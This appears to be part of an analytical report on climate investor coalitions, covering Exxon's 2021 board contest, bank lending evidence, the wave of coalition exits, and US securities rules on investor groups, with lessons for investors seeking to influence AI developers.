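Investors can also make their portfolios greener without changing any company. *Decarbonizing Institutional Investor Portfolios* (Atta-Darkua, Glossner and colleagues, 2025) found that institutions that had joined climate initiatives reduced their portfolios' emissions mainly by holding less of the high-emitting companies and more of the low-emitting ones. An earlier version, covering 2005 to 2019, found some early signs of engagement with the worst emitters after the Paris Agreement. In the 2025 version, Atta-Darkua and colleagues found little evidence of such engagement, and they doubt that investor-led initiatives do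 much to reduce companies' emissions.

### How Exxon lost three board seats

The most famous shareholder victory of the period was at ExxonMobil. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund in San Francisco, nominated four directors to Exxon's board. It owned about 0.02% of the company, worth roughly $40 million. Exxon was on the coalition's list of focus companies, but Engine No. 1 ran the contest.

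Engine No. 1's case was mainly financial. Exxon's shareholders had lost money over the previous decade, even counting dividends, while the S&P 500 had more than tripled. The company had spent heavily on projects that needed high oil prices to pay off, and it lost $22.4 billion in 2020. None of its outside directors had made a career in energy. The fund wanted stricter control of spending, directors who knew the industry and a serious plan in case demand for oil fell. Exxon replied that the candidates were unsuitable and that the fund's ideas would endanger the dividend. It also added new directors of its own and announced a carbon-capture business.

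Several large public pension funds supported the challenge, including California's two largest and New York State's, but they owned far too few shares to win on their own. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of the company. At the annual meeting in May 2021, BlackRock voted for three of the four candidates, and Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. Three candidates won seats on the 12-member board: Gregory Goff, a former refining executive; Kaisa Hietala, who had run a renewable fuels business; and Alexander Karsner, a former US energy official.

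The contest shows how a small owner can get round the problem of size, though at considerable expense. Engine No. 1 had budgeted about $30 million for the campaign. With 0.02% of the shares, it would receive only $200 of every $1 million it added to Exxon's value, so the share price had to rise by about 75% for its shares alone to cover that budget. The fame was probably worth more to Engine No. 1 than any gain on its shares, and within weeks it launched an index fund for investors who liked what it had done. The large managers, whose votes decided the result, spent almost nothing.

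Exxon then made some low-carbon commitments but also expanded its oil and gas production. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net zero by 2050 for its own operations, though not for the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 it bought Denbury, which owns carbon dioxide pipelines, for $4.9 billion, and agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Its oil and gas output rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, largely because of Pioneer, and the company planned to pass 5 million by 2030. In late 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon investment up to 2030 from as much as $30 billion to about $20 billion.

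Exxon also became tougher with shareholders. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over a proposal asking it to cut emissions faster. The investors withdrew the proposal.

Judged by its financial argument, the campaign went well. Exxon earned a record profit of about $56 billion in 2022, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up oil and gas prices and would have made Exxon very profitable under any board. The campaign failed by the standard of anyone who hoped the new directors would make Exxon produce less oil. This isn't very surprising, since the new directors owed the company the same duties as the old ones and had won their seats by promising shareholders better returns. Exxon's growth is also hard to reconcile with House Republicans' claim that the contest was part of a scheme to restrict the supply of oil.

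### Banks that pledged lent like banks that didn't

The banking alliance asked its members to change their own business, and researchers could see their loans. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses the European Central Bank's credit register, which covers almost all corporate loans above €25,000 in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. These members were much larger, with average assets of €446 billion compared with about €30 billion for the others. Before the alliance existed, mining, a category that includes oil and gas, made up 1.39% of the members' worldwide lending, compared with 0.47% for the other banks.

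If a member lends less to a steelmaker, it may be keeping its promise, or the steelmaker may simply need less money. To tell these apart, the economists compared different banks' lending to the same company. If the steelmaker needs less credit, members and other banks should both lend it less, but if the pledge matters, only the members should pull back. They then checked whether members pulled back more from industries they had targeted than from the rest of their customers. In simplified form, the effect of the pledge is

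(members' change in targeted industries − other banks' change there) − (members' change elsewhere − other banks' change elsewhere)

Suppose members cut lending to targeted industries by 10% and other banks cut it by 8%, while in other industries members cut lending by 3% and other banks by 1%. Members cut lending by 2 percentage points more than other banks in both cases, so the comparison shows no effect from the pledge.

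The main results, converted to percentages, were:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of joining | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to companies in targeted industries | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.2% |
| Loans to euro-area mining companies | −0.9% | −12.5% to +12.2% |
| Worldwide loans to mining | +17% | −4% to +43% |
| Borrowers' emissions | −1.4% | −7.2% to +4.7% |

The first row is strong evidence that members didn't withdraw from the industries they had promised to clean up. They were 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to a new customer in those industries. They didn't charge polluters noticeably more, and their lending to renewable power projects didn't speed up after they joined.

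A bank could instead have kept lending and persuaded its customers to pollute less. Sastry and colleagues found no sign of this either, but the evidence is weaker. They could match 844 borrowers to emissions data from Europe's carbon market, and the results don't rule out a 7% cut, which would be worthwhile. They also found members' customers no more likely to adopt formally approved climate targets. But only about 200 companies in the whole register had such targets by 2023, and most of the others were probably too small to consider one.

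Members' ESG ratings rose by about 0.6 of a grade after the alliance began. The economists see this as a reputational reward for pledging, but their calculation covers only members, so it can't show whether other banks' ratings were rising too.

In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues reported that member banks had reduced credit to the industries they targeted, but that banks without a pledge had done much the same. The comparison matters because the alliance could have cited the reduction alone as proof that its members were keeping their word.

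The study covers only banks based in the euro area and ends in 2023, when many members had only recently set their targets, so it doesn't show what American or Japanese members did or what the alliance might have achieved by 2030. The world's 65 largest banks committed more than $900 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, the second annual rise in a row, and BusinessGreen reported that US and Japanese banks led the increase. In October 2026, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* reported that leading banks were weakening, and in some cases dropping, their climate policies.

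### Which demands companies met

Companies agreed to steps that a board can approve quickly, such as forming a committee, publishing a report or setting a target for 2050. They mostly refused or delayed anything that required spending a lot of money soon or selling less of their main product. Even among the easy demands, Hastreiter could trace only the longer-term targets to the coalition.

An AI developer could respond in the same way. Publishing a safety policy is easy, and a promise to pause if a future model proves dangerous requires no action until that model exists. Investors who want more would have to ask for things they can check soon, such as an outside test before the next release or a budget for security this year. The climate record gives little reason to expect developers to agree to the expensive ones.

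### What study would settle the question

The cleanest test would be to choose at random which companies investors press. Altiorem, an online library of research on sustainable finance, describes a small trial of this kind, in which a provider of share indexes wrote to some companies and not others, urging them to commit to science-based climate targets. The letter warned that companies that didn't respond could be dropped from an index. A year later, 21% of the companies that received it had made the commitment, compared with 15.7% of the rest. But the share with a verified target was between 4% and 4.5% in both groups, so the letters increased commitments without increasing verified targets.

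A coalition could run a larger version by drawing up a list of companies, pressing a random half of them now and starting on the others three years later. Researchers would compare capital spending and emissions as well as targets. The difficulty is numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each half contains 80 companies, and that changes in emissions over three years vary between companies by 20 percentage points (one standard deviation). The standard error of the difference between the halves is

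20 × √(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 3.2 points

Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 9 points. They would probably miss a 5-point cut in emissions, and would need about 250 companies in each half to detect it. Existing studies of Climate Action 100+ have the same problem, since it has fewer than 170 focus companies. Hastreiter's results on emissions are good evidence against a large effect, but he could have missed a modest one.

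Researchers could also use the coalition's original selection of the hundred largest emitters. The company ranked 100th was probably very similar to the one ranked 101st, so selection near the cutoff was close to random, and researchers could compare the companies just above and below it. However, there are few such companies, and investors later added some that had missed out. The banking alliance's collapse offers another test. If its rules had restrained members, banks that left early should have increased their lending to polluters before those that stayed did.

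There are far too few frontier AI developers for any of these methods to work. Investors could still leave better evidence than the climate coalitions did. Before meeting a developer, they could lodge a dated request with a third party, along with a forecast of what the developer would do if nobody asked. Recording the request is not hard, since the PRI already kept records of its objectives for the projects that Dimson and colleagues studied. Investors would be less comfortable writing the forecast, because it would sometimes show that the company was already planning to do what they asked.

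## Why members left the climate coalitions

Between December 2022 and October 2025, the largest American members left, two of the net-zero alliances closed, and a third dropped its main promise. Lending and voting records suggest that membership had changed little about how firms lent and voted, so staying should have been only a small burden. The departing firms rarely mentioned politics, though politicians had often written to them shortly before they left.

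### Vanguard and the insurers

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative began in December 2020 with 30 firms managing about $9 trillion. By November 2022 it had nearly 300 firms managing $66 trillion, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Drops Out of Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative*. Members promised to adopt a stewardship strategy, including a voting and escalation policy, consistent with the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 across all the assets they managed (Morrison (2022), *Vanguard Withdraws From Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative*).

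Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on December 7, 2022. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Vanguard exits Net Zero Asset Managers initiative*, Vanguard said that membership had caused confusion about how net-zero approaches apply to broadly diversified index funds, and that it wanted to make clear it speaks for itself. A fund that tracks an index does have to own the oil companies in it, but this was just as true when Vanguard joined in March 2021.

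Kerber and Hussain (2022), in *Vanguard quits net zero climate effort, citing need for independence*, described mounting pressure from Republican politicians on large fund managers. As its index funds grew, Vanguard could hardly avoid owning more of the country's utilities, and it needed a regulator's permission to do so. Republican attorneys general opposed its application, citing its membership of the net zero initiative as a reason. Vanguard left a week later, and Kentucky's attorney general declared victory, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025).

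Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance promised to cut the emissions of the businesses they insured. The German reinsurer Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that insurers could do very little together without a material antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican attorneys general wrote to the members demanding documents, and AXA, Allianz and several others left within weeks. The group gave up its membership model in 2024, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance later did the same (Jessop, 2025, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*).

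The insurers' departures are the best evidence that antitrust fears were sincere. Munich Re openly cited antitrust risk when it left, before the attorneys general wrote. It also faced more of that risk than an investor did, because insurers compete with each other. If they all refuse to cover coal mines, that looks much more like an ordinary boycott than a shareholder's letter to a mining company does.

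### February 2024

Climate Action 100+ announced its second phase in June 2023. Its members now had to get companies to cut emissions instead of just talking about it, and the coalition wanted to hold them more accountable for this, as Wilkes, in *Big investor group urges action, not words, to meet climate goals*, reported. The new duties were milder than that sounds. Climate Action 100+ (2023) listed them in a summary for signatories:

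| Duty | Who has it | How binding it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a yearly plan with objectives, meetings and ways to escalate | Lead investors | Expected, but the investor chooses how to escalate |
| Review each year whether the company met the objectives | Lead investors | Expected |
| Publish votes on flagged resolutions, with reasons | Lead investors and those engaging alone | Expected if lawful, practical and in line with their own policies |
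| Publish the same votes and reasons | All other signatories | Encouraged |
| Work on a theme such as lobbying, or on barriers facing a whole industry | Lead and contributing investors | Optional |
| Return a survey about contacts and participation | All signatories | Possible removal after 12 months |

The survey is the only item on this list with a stated penalty.

On February 15, 2024, JPMorgan's and State Street's fund arms left the coalition and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. Jessop and Kerber (2024), in *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back*, put the loss at nearly $14 trillion of assets, roughly a fifth of the coalition's advertised total. BlackRock's move accounted for $6.6 trillion of that. The bond manager Pimco left the same month, saying membership no longer fitted its approach to sustainability.

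JPMorgan said it no longer needed the coalition because it had built its own stewardship operation, with 40 sustainable investing specialists and a framework for engaging on climate risk, ESG Dive reported. This could well be true, but a firm with 40 specialists could also have stayed at little extra cost.

State Street said the second phase was inconsistent with its independent approach to voting and engagement. This reason is harder to accept, because signatories kept full control of their votes. But the new rules might have made it more awkward for a member to oppose resolutions the coalition had flagged, as State Street had done in three of the four cases Majority Action studied. American fund managers already had to publish their votes. The coalition now also encouraged every signatory to publish its reasons, and expected lead investors to do so where their own policies allowed it.

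BlackRock (2024) gave a legal reason. It said the coalition had focused on disclosure when BlackRock joined in 2020, but the second phase would commit members to using clients' assets to pursue emissions cuts. Making that commitment for all its clients "would raise legal considerations, particularly in the U.S." Climate Action 100+ (2024) replied that it had always been about more than disclosure, because one of its three original requests was for companies to cut emissions. It was right about the history, but BlackRock's legal worry was fair, because many of its clients had never asked it to pursue emissions cuts with their money. This worry concerned a manager's duty to its clients, which is separate from antitrust law, although news reports tended to conflate the two.

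Kirsten Spalding of Ceres, the network that runs the coalition's North American work, told Jessop and Kerber that the organisers had expected the new priorities to make some investors uncomfortable. Several of the coalition's founders instead blamed politicians for the exits, according to Bloomberg's *Climate investors warn we 'can't afford to take a step back'* (2024).

ESG Dive (2024) reported that later in 2024, after the House Judiciary Committee wrote to over 130 members, subsidiaries of Franklin Templeton and Sun Life followed Goldman Sachs's fund arm in leaving. By December, the committee's Republican majority had counted more than 70 departures since its investigation began, for reasons that included obligations under antitrust law.

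That count probably includes some administrative removals. Climate Action 100+'s *Investor Signatories* records that the coalition removed 22 names on one day in August 2024 as an administrative update. It had sent out the compulsory survey about a year earlier, so some of the 22 may simply not have replied.

### The asset managers' initiative drops its pledge

In their coal lawsuit, filed in November 2024, the states treated membership of the asset managers' initiative as a sign of collusion. On December 20, the House committee's Republican leaders wrote to every American member of the initiative and demanded information by January 10.

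BlackRock left just before the deadline. It told clients in a letter that membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials", according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock leaves major climate group amid Wall Street exodus* (2025). It added that membership had never affected how it managed their portfolios, so leaving wouldn't either. The NYU center took this as a candid admission that the pledge had been empty. That may be right, but the letter is weak evidence for it, because a firm accused of conspiring through a climate group has a strong incentive to say the group made no difference.

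The initiative suspended its activities on January 13, 2025. That October, after reviewing its rules, it stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050. Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) quotes the initiative as saying the change reflected "jurisdictional realities".

### The banks leave and the alliance closes

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in early December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by the second week of January. The banks gave little explanation. Goldman said it could meet its climate goals by itself, and Citigroup said it would focus on climate finance for developing countries.

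Canada's six largest banks left before the end of January, and several said they could now do the work outside the alliance. The largest Japanese banks left in March. In April the alliance stopped requiring members to aim strictly for 1.5°C, but HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in early August. HSBC said the alliance had already given banks the framework they needed. Barclays complained that most of the global banks had gone.

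On August 27 the alliance's steering group paused the alliance's work and asked the remaining members to vote on ending membership and offering guidance instead. The group was responding to requests from members, according to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed immediately on October 3. ESG Dive (2025) reports that its guidance on setting targets is still public, in a new version that refers to banks in general instead of the alliance's signatories. Banks can follow this guidance without having made any commitment to one another.

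### How a state punishes a coalition's members

In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which barred state bodies from doing business with financial firms that boycott energy companies. It defined a boycott broadly enough to include penalising a company for not promising to do more than environmental law requires. Several other Republican-led states passed similar laws.

The Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, considered membership of climate coalitions when deciding which firms were boycotting oil. The first list, in August 2022, named BlackRock and nine European firms, including UBS. BlackRock was among the largest shareholders in Texas's oil companies, so it wasn't boycotting oil in any ordinary sense.

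A manager on such a list can lose its state clients. In March 2024 a Texas fund that supports public schools withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock. At the 0.1% fee in Bebchuk and Hirst's example, a manager would lose $8.5 million a year. This is tiny for a firm managing around $10 trillion, but large compared with what stewardship earns. To earn back the lost fees through better stewardship, the manager would have to raise the value of its clients' holdings by $8.5 billion.

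Few departures can be tied to a threatened penalty as directly as those of the American banks. Banks earn fees for selling the bonds of Texas cities and school districts to investors. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton threatened to shut members of the banking alliance out of these deals, and he dropped the threat in January 2025, after the American banks had quit.

Texas also removed BlackRock from the list in the summer of 2025, after the company had left the managers' initiative, and relations have since become warm. Bernd reports that in May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, joined Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift for training 12,000 Texans in the electrical trades. In September another BlackRock executive described the data-centre boom as a "generational" opportunity and cited an estimate that it could draw up to $10.3 trillion of investment by 2032. The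 gift came too late to explain the removal, but it suggests what a large manager would put at risk in Texas by joining a campaign to slow down AI. The state wants the data centres and has already acted against coalitions it dislikes.

Leaving gave the firms limited protection in court, because a lawsuit can cover what a firm did while it was a member. Vanguard had been out of the managers' initiative for almost two years when the states sued it over coal, and BlackRock's exit in January 2025 didn't end the case against it.

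### Asset owners pull the other way

Some clients objected to the exits. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, said in February 2024 that his office would consider them when choosing managers for the city's pension money. BlackRock had promised a separate voting option for clients who wanted to prioritise climate goals, but Lander complained that this put such clients in a "small silo" while BlackRock voted most of its shares against even minimal climate disclosure (Fortune, 2024).

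That May, asset owners with $4.6 trillion declared that they remained fully committed to Climate Action 100+. They made the universal owner's argument in their statement, which *Investor statement in support of Climate Action 100+* (Barnett, Jenkinson and Mastagni, 2024) reproduces. The signatories include Railpen and Scottish Widows, which have since taken up AI as an issue.

A few owners then moved their money. In early 2025 The People's Pension, a British fund that had signed the statement, transferred £28 billion from State Street to Amundi and Invesco, citing sustainability and stewardship. The Dutch healthcare workers' fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock later that year. In November Lander recommended that the city's pension funds look for a replacement for BlackRock, which managed about $42 billion for them.

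Each of the two European withdrawals was larger than the one by the Texas schools fund, so the managers can't have left simply to keep their largest clients. Part of the explanation is that the European clients acted a year or more after the managers had left. Climate-minded clients also had no equivalent of a subpoena, a lawsuit or a ban on selling bonds, and they hadn't made membership a firm condition. Invesco left Climate Action 100+ in March 2024, and The People's Pension still hired it a year later.

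Better contracts between asset owners and managers might have helped keep managers in the coalitions. In *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?*, Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes (2026) report on workshops they held in late 2025 with more than 60 asset owners and managers, who together had $40–50 trillion. The managers said that owners' views on climate rarely appeared in their contracts. American managers felt caught between clients who wanted opposite things. A manager in that position can expect complaints whatever it does, and will tend to give way to the client that can hurt it more.

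### Testing four explanations

Members may have left because they feared antitrust liability, because politicians punished them, because the coalitions asked too much, or because they cared less about climate than before. Several firms belonged to two groups at once, which helps to separate these explanations:

| Firm | Climate Action 100+ | Its net-zero alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlackRock | Moved to its international arm, February 2024 | Left the managers' initiative, January 2025 |
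| JPMorgan | Fund arm left, February 2024 | Left the banking alliance, January 2025 |
| State Street | Left, February 2024 | Still in the managers' initiative, January 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs | Fund arm left, 2024 | Left the banking alliance, December 2024 |

By February 2024, Republicans had been attacking all these groups for more than a year. If political pressure alone had driven the exits, BlackRock, JPMorgan and State Street would probably have left both of their groups at about the same time. But Climate Action 100+ differed from the other group that month because its second phase was due to take full effect in June. The new duties were light, but they probably explain when these firms left, because they forced each firm to decide whether to sign up again at a time when signing had become risky.

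Stricter duties don't explain why members left the banking alliance. It was loosening its rules in April 2025, and three of the largest European banks left afterwards.

Fear of antitrust law explains the insurers' departures well and the other members' departures less well. In February 2024 no court had ruled on Climate Action 100+, and the coal lawsuit was still nine months away. A firm may fear even a case it expects to win, because answering subpoenas and defending a lawsuit are expensive. House Republicans had subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street in December 2023, S&P Global reported, two months before the two firms acted. But State Street was still in the managers' initiative in January 2025, when it was already a defendant in a case in which the plaintiffs used that membership against it. A firm that saw membership mainly as a legal danger would surely have left by then.

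The retaliation explanation fits the American exits of the following winter best. The banks had accepted the alliance's rules for years, and those rules did not change in December 2024. The banks left between the presidential election and the inauguration, and Texas rewarded them almost immediately. Each exit that came a few weeks after a letter from Congress is weaker evidence on its own, because Congress and the states sent so many letters that almost any departure would have come soon after one. The House committee regularly claimed credit for exits, but that does not prove it caused them.

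The three European banks that left in the summer of 2025 are based in London and Zurich, but they do a lot of business in the United States, which exposed them to retaliation by American politicians. Texas had already acted against all three. UBS was on the original list, the comptroller added HSBC in 2023, and Paxton barred Barclays from the state's bond market in January 2024. They stayed in the alliance for another year and a half or more and left only after their American competitors had gone, which suggests that the other banks' departures influenced them more than Texas's actions did.

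Canada's banks also have large American businesses. A 2024 Canadian law gave them another reason to leave by making it easier to penalise companies for environmental claims they couldn't support.

It is harder to test whether members' commitment weakened, because many may never have been strongly committed. BlackRock supported only 10% of the climate resolutions it voted on in 2023, while it was still in both groups. The NYU center also cites ShareAction's finding that members of the managers' initiative had only slightly better voting records on climate than other managers. Capital Group and T. Rowe Price supported fewer climate resolutions than BlackRock, and both were still members after BlackRock left. So weak commitment doesn't predict who leaves. A firm that never intended to do much can stay in a group for years if nobody penalizes it for being a member.

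Some investors who did care had become disillusioned. Participants in the workshops told Gosling and colleagues that climate now competes for attention with energy security, geopolitics and AI, and many worried that they had set targets they couldn't meet. They were tired of coalitions that multiplied, widened their goals and took up a lot of time while other investors benefited without contributing. Most participants were heads of responsible investment, and their colleagues are unlikely to be keener. Investors in Asia, by contrast, still saw climate action as an uncontroversial part of economic growth.

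The evidence suggests that members valued these groups too little to defend them. The second phase determined when the first big exits happened, and American politicians applied most of the pressure behind both waves of exits. Many of the later leavers seem to have followed the example of the earlier ones.

### Why Climate Action 100+ outlasted the banking alliance

Climate Action 100+ began with 225 investors, grew to over 700 and still had more than 600 in January 2026, across 33 markets. The member count overstates the coalition's strength because it includes a church pension fund and a trillion-dollar manager as one member each. Hastreiter calculated that members together owned an average of 4% of each focus company in 2017 and 19.5% in 2023. That share must have fallen sharply when BlackRock's US parent and State Street left.

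The members that stayed are also harder to pressure. Many are pension funds, insurers or religious funds that invest for their own beneficiaries, so Texas can't take their clients away. The chair of the coalition's steering committee comes from Phoenix, a British insurance group, and other representatives come from Canada, Mexico, Australia and Asia. Asset owners can stay on as supporters without having to meet with companies.

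The banks depended much more on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten banks belong to an alliance, and each values its membership at $1 million a year for every other member, because common standards are more useful when more competitors follow them. At the start, membership is worth $9 million a year to each bank. The political and legal cost of staying ranges from $9.5 million for the most exposed bank to $0.5 million for the least exposed, in steps of $1 million.

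At first, only the most exposed of the ten banks has a reason to leave. Once it does, membership is worth $8 million to each remaining bank, so the bank with a cost of $8.5 million leaves too. The value of membership then falls to $7 million, and a third bank leaves. This continues until no banks are left.

Most of the real alliance's members were still in it when they voted to close it, so it didn't follow the example exactly. But the example matches Barclays's complaint and shows why concessions came too late. Dropping the strict 1.5°C rule made membership a little less demanding but didn't bring back the American banks that had made it worthwhile.

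A member of Climate Action 100+ depends mainly on the few other investors who work on the same company. They can keep meeting with that company without State Street, though the company may take them less seriously.

### What former members did with their own targets

As members of Climate Action 100+, the fund arms of JPMorgan and State Street had promised only to press other companies, so leaving cancelled no targets of their own. The banks in the alliance did have their own targets, and not all have kept them. In February 2025, about two months after leaving the alliance, Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net zero by 2050 for the emissions it finances, along with its 2030 targets for high-emitting industries. The Singaporean banks DBS, OCBC and UOB stayed until the alliance closed and told the Business Times that they would keep their targets (Lim, 2025, *Regulators, industry groups may need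 to fill gap*).

The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) assessed 36 large banks and found that they had become less ambitious about climate overall during the previous three years. Some had cancelled commitments and targets outright, and none of the banks it had followed throughout set a new 2030 target in 2026. Still, 30 of the 36 call climate change a key risk to their business.

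Target-setting peaked in 2022 and 2023, when the alliance was still growing or near its height, so the end of the alliance can't have started this decline. Part of the decline was also inevitable, because members had to set their targets within 18 to 36 months of joining, and banks that joined in 2021 had mostly finished by 2024. The deadlines don't explain why banks cancelled targets they had already set.

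Banks that keep their targets no longer have an alliance that compares their progress with that of their peers. Maria Teresa Punzi, a researcher at Singapore Management University, told the Business Times that this could leave "zombie targets", which banks never turn into measurable progress. Sastry and colleagues' findings suggest that many targets were already like that while the alliance was operating.

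## What US securities rules allow investors to do together

Investors who jointly press AI developers would also have to follow US securities rules on large shareholders. These rules require investors to disclose joint pressure on a company but, unlike antitrust law, don't forbid it. The disclosure is burdensome enough to give index-fund managers a reason to stay out of a coalition.

### The 5% threshold

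Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must report the stake publicly. The standard report is Schedule 13D, due within five business days. The investor must disclose where the money came from, why it bought the shares, what it plans for the company and any agreements it has about the shares. It must file an amendment within two business days of any material change.

Schedule 13G is a much shorter form. To use it, an index-fund manager must certify that it doesn't hold the shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company. Lawyers call these investors passive, although most of them vote and meet with management. They don't have to describe any plans, and they have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to report a material change.

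The Big Three depend on the short form because they are usually among the largest shareholders of S&P 500 companies, as Almazora notes. Their stakes shift as customers move money in or out of index funds. A change of 1% or more in a holder's stake can require an amendment to Schedule 13D, according to SEC (2017) staff answers last updated in November 2026. A manager using the long form at hundreds of companies would need to watch each stake and be ready to file within two days.

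The long form can also give a false impression. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026), a letter from a research group funded by individuals, foundations and corporations, points out that a Schedule 13D signals to the market that the investor may be seeking control. That can contradict what an index fund has told its own customers, and executives may become more guarded with the fund.

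In Bebchuk and Hirst's example, a manager had no financial reason to spend more than $10,000 on improving a company. The legal work on a single Schedule 13D could easily cost that much. The SEC's staff allows an investor that switched to a 13D from the shorter Schedule 13G to return to the 13G once it no longer seeks to influence control of the company.

### When several investors count as one

Investors who act together in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares form a "group". The law treats the group as a single investor and adds up its members' shares. Suppose six pension funds each own 1% of an AI developer. None has to file anything individually, but if they agree to vote for the same director, they become a group with 6% and have to report it.

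A group can use the short form only if every member qualifies for it. An index manager that owns 7% of the developer could therefore have to file Schedule 13D if it formed a group with one activist fund, even if the fund owned almost nothing. Engine No. 1, for example, owned only about 0.02% of Exxon.

Investors can legally form a group, and the group can file a joint Schedule 13D and keep working together. Many pension funds could avoid the filing at the largest AI companies because their combined stake would be below the 5% threshold. At a company worth $3 trillion, 5% of the shares would cost $150 billion, far more than Railpen's entire £34 billion. A dozen funds of that size could agree on every vote and remain below the threshold, but they would probably cross it if BlackRock or Vanguard joined the agreement.

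It is less clear how much contact turns separate investors into a group. When the SEC revised its rules in October 2023, it chose not to adopt a safe harbor, or guaranteed exemption, for communications among institutional investors, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). It gave examples instead. Kelley Drye's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rules Governing Beneficial Ownership Reporting* lists four things that shareholders can do together without forming a group:

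- They can discuss a company with each other, if they take no further action.
- They can meet with its management, again without further action.
- They can recommend changes to the structure and composition of its board, as long as they don't discuss individual directors or expanding the board and don't promise each other how to vote on management's candidates.
- They can submit a non-binding shareholder proposal under Rule 14a-8.

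Thompson Coburn's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G* explains that a shareholder can also listen to an activist who wants its support, as long as the shareholder doesn't commit to anything. The SEC was stricter about advance tips. A large investor that deliberately tells others it is about to file a Schedule 13D has probably formed a group with them.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation complains that the 2023 guidance replaced a clear test with a vague one. Investors had thought they couldn't be treated as a group unless they made an agreement. The SEC then wrote that they could form a group without an express agreement, though it still expected some evidence of concerted action. The committee imagines an index manager who hears an activist criticise a director, independently reaches the same conclusion and votes against that director. The manager might later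 be accused of forming a group with the activist, so it has a reason to attend in "listen only" mode or skip the meeting. The SEC partly answered this complaint by saying that similar actions aren't conclusive evidence of a group, but the committee is right that the guidance doesn't explain how much more evidence would be needed.

The SEC's staff has been more lenient toward investors who negotiate together to buy shares. In an answer from November 17, 2026, it said that investors in a company's share sale can bargain jointly over the terms, with one lead investor and one set of lawyers, without this alone making them a group. Each must decide for itself whether to take part, and the contract can't require them to vote together afterwards. A lead investor may therefore negotiate a price for everyone, but the answer doesn't give the same assurance to one who negotiates over how the company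 behaves.

### How hard a manager can press

Even a manager acting alone can lose the short form by pressing a company too hard. On February 11, 2025, the SEC's staff issued a stricter interpretation of what counts as influencing control. A manager can be disqualified just by calling for the sale of the company or a large part of its assets, a restructuring, or the election of directors the company didn't nominate.

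For other requests, whether a manager can keep using the short form depends on how it makes them. It can tell executives its views on a subject and how those views may affect its votes. But it may lose the short form if it recommends "specific actions on a social, environmental, or political policy" and states or hints that its support for a director depends on the company's response. The staff gave the same warning about executive pay and takeover defences, so a manager would gain little by presenting AI safety as a governance matter.

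A manager that holds 7% of an AI developer can tell the board that it would like outside experts to test new models, and that it considers the oversight of AI risk when it votes on directors. If it adds that it will oppose the chair unless the tests start by spring, it may have to switch to Schedule 13D. It can still vote against the chair without giving that warning. The guidance leaves managers free to vote as they choose but discourages them from bargaining with those votes, and a company is less likely to give way if it hasn't been told how the manager will vote.

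BlackRock and Vanguard responded by holding fewer meetings with companies for a time. Boards and the activists challenging them became less able to tell what the companies' biggest shareholders thought (Freedman, Mantel and Astore, *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage*, 2026). Large investors later resumed the meetings, and some began sending agendas in advance and stating the purpose of the conversation, according to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs* (2026).

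The staff clarified its position on September 2, 2026, with three more answers. A manager doesn't lose the short form just because it:

- accepts a company's invitation to discuss past or upcoming votes;
- explains its views to someone who is campaigning for votes at the company;
- contacts a company to understand what it has said in its filings or in public.

These answers would allow a manager to ask an AI developer what its annual report means by "robust" safety testing and, after voting against a director, to explain the vote to the developer. They don't cover a manager that requests a meeting to change something, so the 2025 interpretation still applies there. The law firm Goodwin's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement* (2026) adds that coordinating with other shareholders can raise separate problems, which the SEC took up five weeks later.

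### The SEC's report on the Exxon vote

On October 7, 2026, the SEC published Release 34-106611, a report on Climate Action 100+ and the 2021 election of Exxon's directors. The SEC brought no charges and found no violations, but wrote that it had "serious concerns" about how some fund managers in the coalition had behaved. The SEC can publish its investigative findings as guidance without bringing a case. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the SEC rarely does this, and describes the release as part of a wider campaign against investor activism on climate.

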